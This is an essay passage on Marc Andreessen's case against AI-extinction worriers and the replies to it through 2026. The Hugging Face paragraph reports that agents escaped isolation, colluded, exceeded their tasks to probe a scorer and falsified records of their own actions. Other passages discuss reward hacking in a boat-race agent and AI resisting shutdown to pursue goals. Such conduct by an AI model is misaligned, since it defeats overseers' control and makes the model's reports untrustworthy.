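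These figures describe what people were willing to say on one podcast. A guest who privately thinks the worriers belong to a cult may be too polite to say so, and Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why anyone argues as they do. The study therefore can't refute Andreessen's account of the worriers' motives, but it suggests that most critics of the worriers' position can argue against it without discussing motives.

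Andreessen was one of the guests, and the researchers compared one of his arguments with one of Yudkowsky's. They found two root disagreements, one about whether the case for extinction has any testable content, and the other about whether it contradicts itself by imagining a machine that is clever enough to destroy the world but can only follow a rule blindly. The researchers concluded that the dispute was partly about what kind of claim people should accept as evidence.

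### Testable hypotheses and goals

Andreessen also demands a testable hypothesis and asks how anyone would know that they were getting into a danger zone. These challenges are better than the ones about motives, and pointing out that people who fear advanced AI support nuclear power doesn't answer either of them.

If the prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to publish the result, but researchers can test parts of it earlier. Yudkowsky said on the podcast that the critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators or get past security, and researchers can look for those abilities. Andreessen's complaint still has some force, because Yudkowsky also expects a superintelligent AI to hide its escape. If finding deception confirms the theory and finding none doesn't count against it, a critic can reasonably ask what would count against it. People who fear AI need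 to say in advance which results would reassure them.

Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals because it isn't alive confuses two meanings of "goal": something a system desires and something it acts to bring about. A chess program presumably doesn't feel a desire to win, but it picks moves that lead to a win and changes its plan when the opponent interferes. The argument that AI could cause human extinction requires only goals of the second kind. As Swoboda and colleagues explain it, a system with almost any final aim would have reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, because it can't finish its task otherwise. It wouldn't need an evolved survival instinct. This reasoning may be wrong about the systems people actually build, but comparing AI to a toaster doesn't refute it.

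The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 bears on these questions about AI, though not on the worriers' motives. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August by the evaluation group METR. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack, even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Their apparent purpose was to learn how an automatic scorer worked. This is strong evidence of goals in the chess program's sense. However, the aim of passing came from the test, and the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable to analyse the records. The OpenAI agents also looked for ways to falsify or delete the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed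 that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. They managed to falsify small parts of about 7% of the records that METR evaluated. They were trying to deceive a scorer rather than escape for good, but researchers could find and count the attempts, so at least this part of Yudkowsky's case can be tested.

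## How Andreessen's side answered, 2023 to 2026

Even if Andreessen accepted that the best-known people worried about AI favor nuclear reactors and vaccines, he could still criticize them on many other grounds. He and his allies made some of the arguments below. Other people made the rest, and the most interesting one came from an opponent.

### One dial for all of progress

Mowshowitz had guessed that Andreessen and Cowen saw politics as a single dial for progress, and he developed the idea into a better argument than either man had made. In this theory, the dial's setting depends on how many permissions a society requires and how many restrictions it imposes, in housing and energy as much as in AI.

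Someone who believes in the dial can agree that the ideal policy would be to support progress almost everywhere and make one careful exception to prevent extinction. But they think nobody can carry it out, because campaigning for the exception turns the whole dial down and does harm in every other field. They think it does harm within AI too, because the new rules favour established companies and restrict everyday uses without reducing the real danger. So they praise progress in public and judge an argument by which way it moves the dial, whether or not it is true. If they do anything about extinction, they do it quietly, through officials and private research.

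If the theory is right, it doesn't matter that people who fear advanced AI like technology, because the public will hear only their calls for less of it.

Mowshowitz's best evidence is an exchange between Cowen and the economist Robin Hanson about Covid-19. In March 2020 Hanson wanted to let small groups choose to infect themselves and then isolate. Cowen had linked Hanson's name to the weak lockdown in the Netherlands, and Hanson protested that he had never proposed letting the virus spread unchecked. Cowen answered that politics would filter any such proposal, and that "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent". Mowshowitz thinks Covid policy mostly did work as Cowen described, with one side always wanting to do more and the other wanting to return to normal. But people gradually became more sensible about surfaces, meeting outdoors and singing, and he credits those who kept supporting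 sensible precautions while opposing silly ones.

So Cowen held something like the theory, at least about a pandemic. There is less reason to attribute it to Andreessen. In the Stratechery interview, Thompson suggested several reasons Andreessen might dismiss the doomers, including that governments can't find a reasonable middle path, as Covid had shown. Andreessen said his reason was "a little bit more subtle" and then complained that the doomers' case is unscientific. He thinks they are wrong, which is how Thompson later summed up his position.

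Andreessen also distinguished between fields of technology in his own economic history, which he gave that autumn to the writer James Pethokoukis in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. Since about 1970, he said, some sectors had advanced quickly because people were free to innovate in them, while healthcare, education and housing had stagnated. He thought the price of a wall-sized television was heading towards $100 and that of a four-year degree towards $1 million. Software had enjoyed a "free pass", he said, because people find a microchip less threatening than a dam. If regulators could hold back nuclear power for decades while computing advanced rapidly, they can evidently restrain one field without restraining them all.

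One of Mowshowitz's readers made the same objection, that slowing nuclear power and genetic engineering hadn't stopped the rest of technology. The reader added that if people can't restrain one dangerous technology without restraining all the others, they should probably slow everything down, since nuclear weapons are already more than they can comfortably handle.

Mowshowitz believed enough of the theory to propose several trades, in addition to the joint campaign for progress in other fields. The two sides could stop pretending and work out how far the theory is true. In return for private support, the worriers could concentrate on AI companies and key officials, where a narrow exception might survive. They could also talk less about slowing down and more about spending as much on safety as on capabilities, an idea he took from Geoffrey Hinton. Cowen, who was tired of discussing extinction,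 could decline to discuss it in public. One commenter doubted that the worriers could keep such a bargain, because a mass movement against AI might appear whether they wanted it or not.

### The manifesto and nuclear power

Andreessen himself linked worry about AI to hostility to growth. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that a "mass demoralization campaign" had been running for six decades "against technology and against life", and listed the names used for it. "Existential risk" is first on the list, which also includes "sustainability", "Precautionary Principle", "trust and safety" and "de-growth".

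In October Andreessen went further than in the June essay, where dislike of technology was only implicit. He described existential risk as part of a campaign against technology and said that people captured by its ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, which he described as a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage. He also used the word "Luddites" this time, though he was complaining about critics of markets and paired them with Communists. He said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people.

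Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) makes the fairest short criticism, which is that Andreessen would have made a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself if he had stopped after describing the lives AI could save. His list of enemies groups people who want opposite things. Supporters of de-growth want rich economies to produce and consume less, while Mowshowitz wants growth to speed up. Émile Torres fits the list well enough, but Yudkowsky doesn't.

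Nuclear power is Andreessen's main cautionary example. In the manifesto, he claimed that people invented the precautionary principle to stop civilian nuclear power, and he called that perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. Historians usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy, especially on clean air. Andreessen told Pethokoukis that Richard Nixon had called for a thousand new reactors and then created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which approved no new plant for 40 years.

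The history is more complicated. Gerald Ford signed the act that set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974. The commission went on licensing reactors already under construction, but it issued no permit to build a new one between 1978 and 2012. Utilities were also cancelling orders, partly because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. Still, Andreessen is right that not building a power station does harm that nobody sees. His own example, the millions of people who die each year from burning wood and other biomass indoors, is less convincing, because an American regulator had little to do with how poor villagers in other countries cook.

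Andreessen then told Pethokoukis that if he knows someone's opinion on nuclear power, he basically knows their other political views, including their views on Israel and Palestine. If so, Yudkowsky and Soares, who champion nuclear power, should agree with him about AI. He could answer that they are rare exceptions, and the pattern may well hold among the general public, but Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to spread the fear that Andreessen was trying to explain.

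An ally pushed the comparison further in From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress*. The essay describes well-funded activists with "a pseudo-religious fervor" who destroy a young science with hypothetical doomsday scenarios, and then says that they were the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s, the "nuclear Doomers". Andreessen had said that his enemies weren't bad people, but the essay says that anyone who believes in progress as a moral good must also believe that some people are "a fundamental moral evil".

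Jason Crawford, who also supports progress and thinks nuclear regulation went badly wrong, drew a more useful lesson from it. Replying to readers of his newsletter, Roots of Progress, he said that much of the work on nuclear safety had been very good. Containment structures were part of the reason the Three Mile Island accident caused no casualties. He thought the bad part was the system of review and approval, which gave regulators no incentive to balance costs and benefits. A regulator who is blamed for accidents, but never for power stations that don't get built, will tend to refuse permission. Crawford wants effective safety engineering for AI without an agency like that, and he opposes a pause. One reader replied that nobody can tell in advance what the real risks will be.

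Crawford's distinction weakens the nuclear analogy a good deal, because someone can want containment structures and still think the commission was a disaster. It helps Yudkowsky less than some other worriers, because the shutdown he wants would be stricter than any approval system Crawford complains about. Yudkowsky therefore has to argue that the danger is far greater than a meltdown, and the history of nuclear power can't show whether he is right.

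### Clark, Sacks and who profits

Andreessen's argument about Baptists and Bootleggers never depended on what people worried about AI think of technology. He repeated it to Pethokoukis in the autumn of 2023, describing the Baptists as mostly "writers and science-fiction-oriented people" and saying the Bootleggers were operating openly at the British government's AI Safety Summit.

Two years later, Anthropic, a company that builds some of the most capable AI systems and also warns about them, faced a similar argument. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called himself "a true technology optimist" who was also "deeply afraid" in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), which he had first given as a speech at a conference in Berkeley.

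Clark uses "optimism" in a different sense from the worriers' reply, though the two sound alike. He defines technology optimists as people who think someone can build artificial general intelligence, perhaps soon, and pessimists as people who think it impossible. By that definition, a person who expects superhuman AI next year and dreads it is an optimist. Clark is also hopeful about controlling AI, though he doesn't think success is certain. He doesn't mention reactors or vaccines.

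Clark's fear comes partly from an AI agent that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, trained to play a boat-racing video game and wrote about in 2016. Its goal was the score, so instead of finishing the race it kept circling back to the same high-scoring barrel, hitting walls and catching fire on the way. Clark thinks today's language models have the same problem, since their training rewards something that only roughly matches being helpful.

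David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's advantage. He also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

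Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman sided with Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought that treating talk of safety as a commercial tactic was convenient for people who want AI to move faster.

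Clark does support Sacks's case in one line of the speech, where he said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". But he then asked mostly for disclosure. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share data on employment, mental health and misaligned systems. Publishing data is probably easier for a large company than for a small one, but requiring it would restrict competitors far less than a licence that shuts them out.

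Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, and Amodei answered in more detail than before (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Amodei said Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down the leading AI companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies whose revenue or training spending fell below a certain level, or applied only to the most advanced models. Sacks replied that any AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans get their driving licences, and that models would queue for approval while China faced no such limit. Kahn pointed out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000, though he granted that big chains probably find it easier to comply.

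Amodei's exemptions are the right kind of answer because anyone can read a bill and see whom it covers. They protect a startup well below the threshold but do less for one about to cross it, which may be the competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear. The complaint about the queue is separate, since the queue would delay Anthropic's models too. Neither complaint depends on whether Anthropic's leaders dislike technology.

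### Is AI too large an exception?

If AI will drive most future progress, a person who supports every technology except AI may be giving up most of technology's benefits. Andreessen has supplied the premises for this argument. He told Pethokoukis that AI could "drive everything else" for decades. In the manifesto, he called AI a universal problem solver, wrote that any slowing of it will cause deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The writer at From the New World expects a slowdown to kill hundreds of thousands of Americans, if not millions.

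Neither quite concludes that the worriers can't call themselves pro-technology. Barnett, who was friendlier to the worriers, came close to that conclusion in objecting to calling AI an exception.

The worriers should admit how much they are asking people to give up. Several of them want an end to ageing and disease, and advanced AI may be the fastest way to get it. Their position allows most of today's AI, but the systems they want to delay could be the ones that find the cures.

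How much this counts against them depends on how great the danger is. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously to Andreessen, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. Delaying it by a year would then mean 60 million more deaths, or 0.75% of the world's population. Even without counting future generations, the delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

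A delay that did nothing for safety would only lead to more deaths, so people who fear AI also have to show that researchers could use the extra time to make it safer. But Andreessen can compare delay to murder only because he has already dismissed the risk of extinction. Someone who put that risk at 10% could want the extra year no matter how much they liked technology.

### The public turns against AI

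The worriers' reply describes a fairly small group of writers and researchers, who by 2026 were only a small part of the opposition to AI. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published that April, a March protest outside Anthropic's office against the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men. An NBC News poll found that voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

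These voters mostly worry about things other than existential risk. Transformer reports that job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance rank fairly high among the public's concerns about AI. Every demographic group in a 2025 Seismic poll put existential risk last. Some of the anger is about the power of rich executives. When someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in April, PauseAI condemned the attack, but many people outside the movement cheered it on social media. The man police arrested had written about existential risk.

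In 2023 Andreessen had expected the opposite division. He told Pethokoukis that ordinary people were mostly optimistic about technology, and that his manifesto was a criticism of elites. He trusted what people do over what they say, and noted that tech critics type their complaints on iPhones. He could still make that point, since people can use a chatbot every day and dislike the company behind it. But if elites had talked the public into fearing AI, the public would probably share the fear those elites talk about most.

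The investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for the public's mood. According to Kahn, Amodei answered that the main cause was "a crisis of trust" and that AI companies hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised. The Seismic ranking supports Amodei's explanation, though years of alarming talk may have put people off AI without persuading them that it will kill everyone. Clark had noticed the change by October 2025, when he said the debate was moving rapidly from elites to the public. He described a relative's nightmare of being stuck in traffic behind a robot car, honking and screaming but unable to do anything.

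Some worriers now want this wider public on their side. Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns about extinction, told Transformer that the movement should seek out people worried about their children or about data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a populist movement would end up dropping the issue of extinction risk altogether.

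The worriers' reply describes such a coalition less well as it grows. A parent who objects to a data centre behind a school may love or hate nuclear power, and we can't learn which from polls about AI. Fear of losing a job to a machine is much closer to what troubled the original Luddites than to Yudkowsky's argument that AI will cause human extinction. People can have that fear without disliking technology, but Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for nuclear reactors isn't evidence of what they think.

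### What Andreessen was saying in 2026

Andreessen hasn't disowned the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 his firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast episode in which he and his business partner discuss the manifesto.

In his newer interviews, Andreessen seems to spend more time on forecasts than on motives. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (April 2026), he argues that, given the messy reality of eight billion people, both utopians and doomers are "too optimistic about the pace of change". He had also rejected both utopian and apocalyptic visions in 2023. The argument about pace is better than the one about cults, because a worrier can answer it with evidence about AI without first having to defend their own character.

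That month he also said that stories of AI destroying jobs "are all fake" and predicted a "massive jobs boom", according to Common Dreams. In May Meta cut 8,000 jobs, one of several rounds of layoffs that companies attributed at least partly to AI. These layoffs make it hard to defend his claim that the stories are all fake, though cuts at a few companies don't rule out a boom elsewhere.

*Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, May 2026) covered nuclear energy as well as AI. Andreessen argued that AI's long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive, despite growing public fear of automation and surveillance. In another interview, a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology and the Future of Humanity*, he again defended technological progress as one of humanity's most powerful tools for solving problems.

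In 2023 Andreessen complained that doomers are paid to be doomers, and he has since made a similar charge. According to Transformer, he has dismissed efforts to communicate about AI risk as "propaganda" that runs on "unaccountable dark money". The pro-AI side has political money too. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million.

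Andreessen doesn't seem to have answered the worriers' reply directly. The closest he has come is his remark to Pethokoukis about how much a person's opinion on nuclear power reveals about them.
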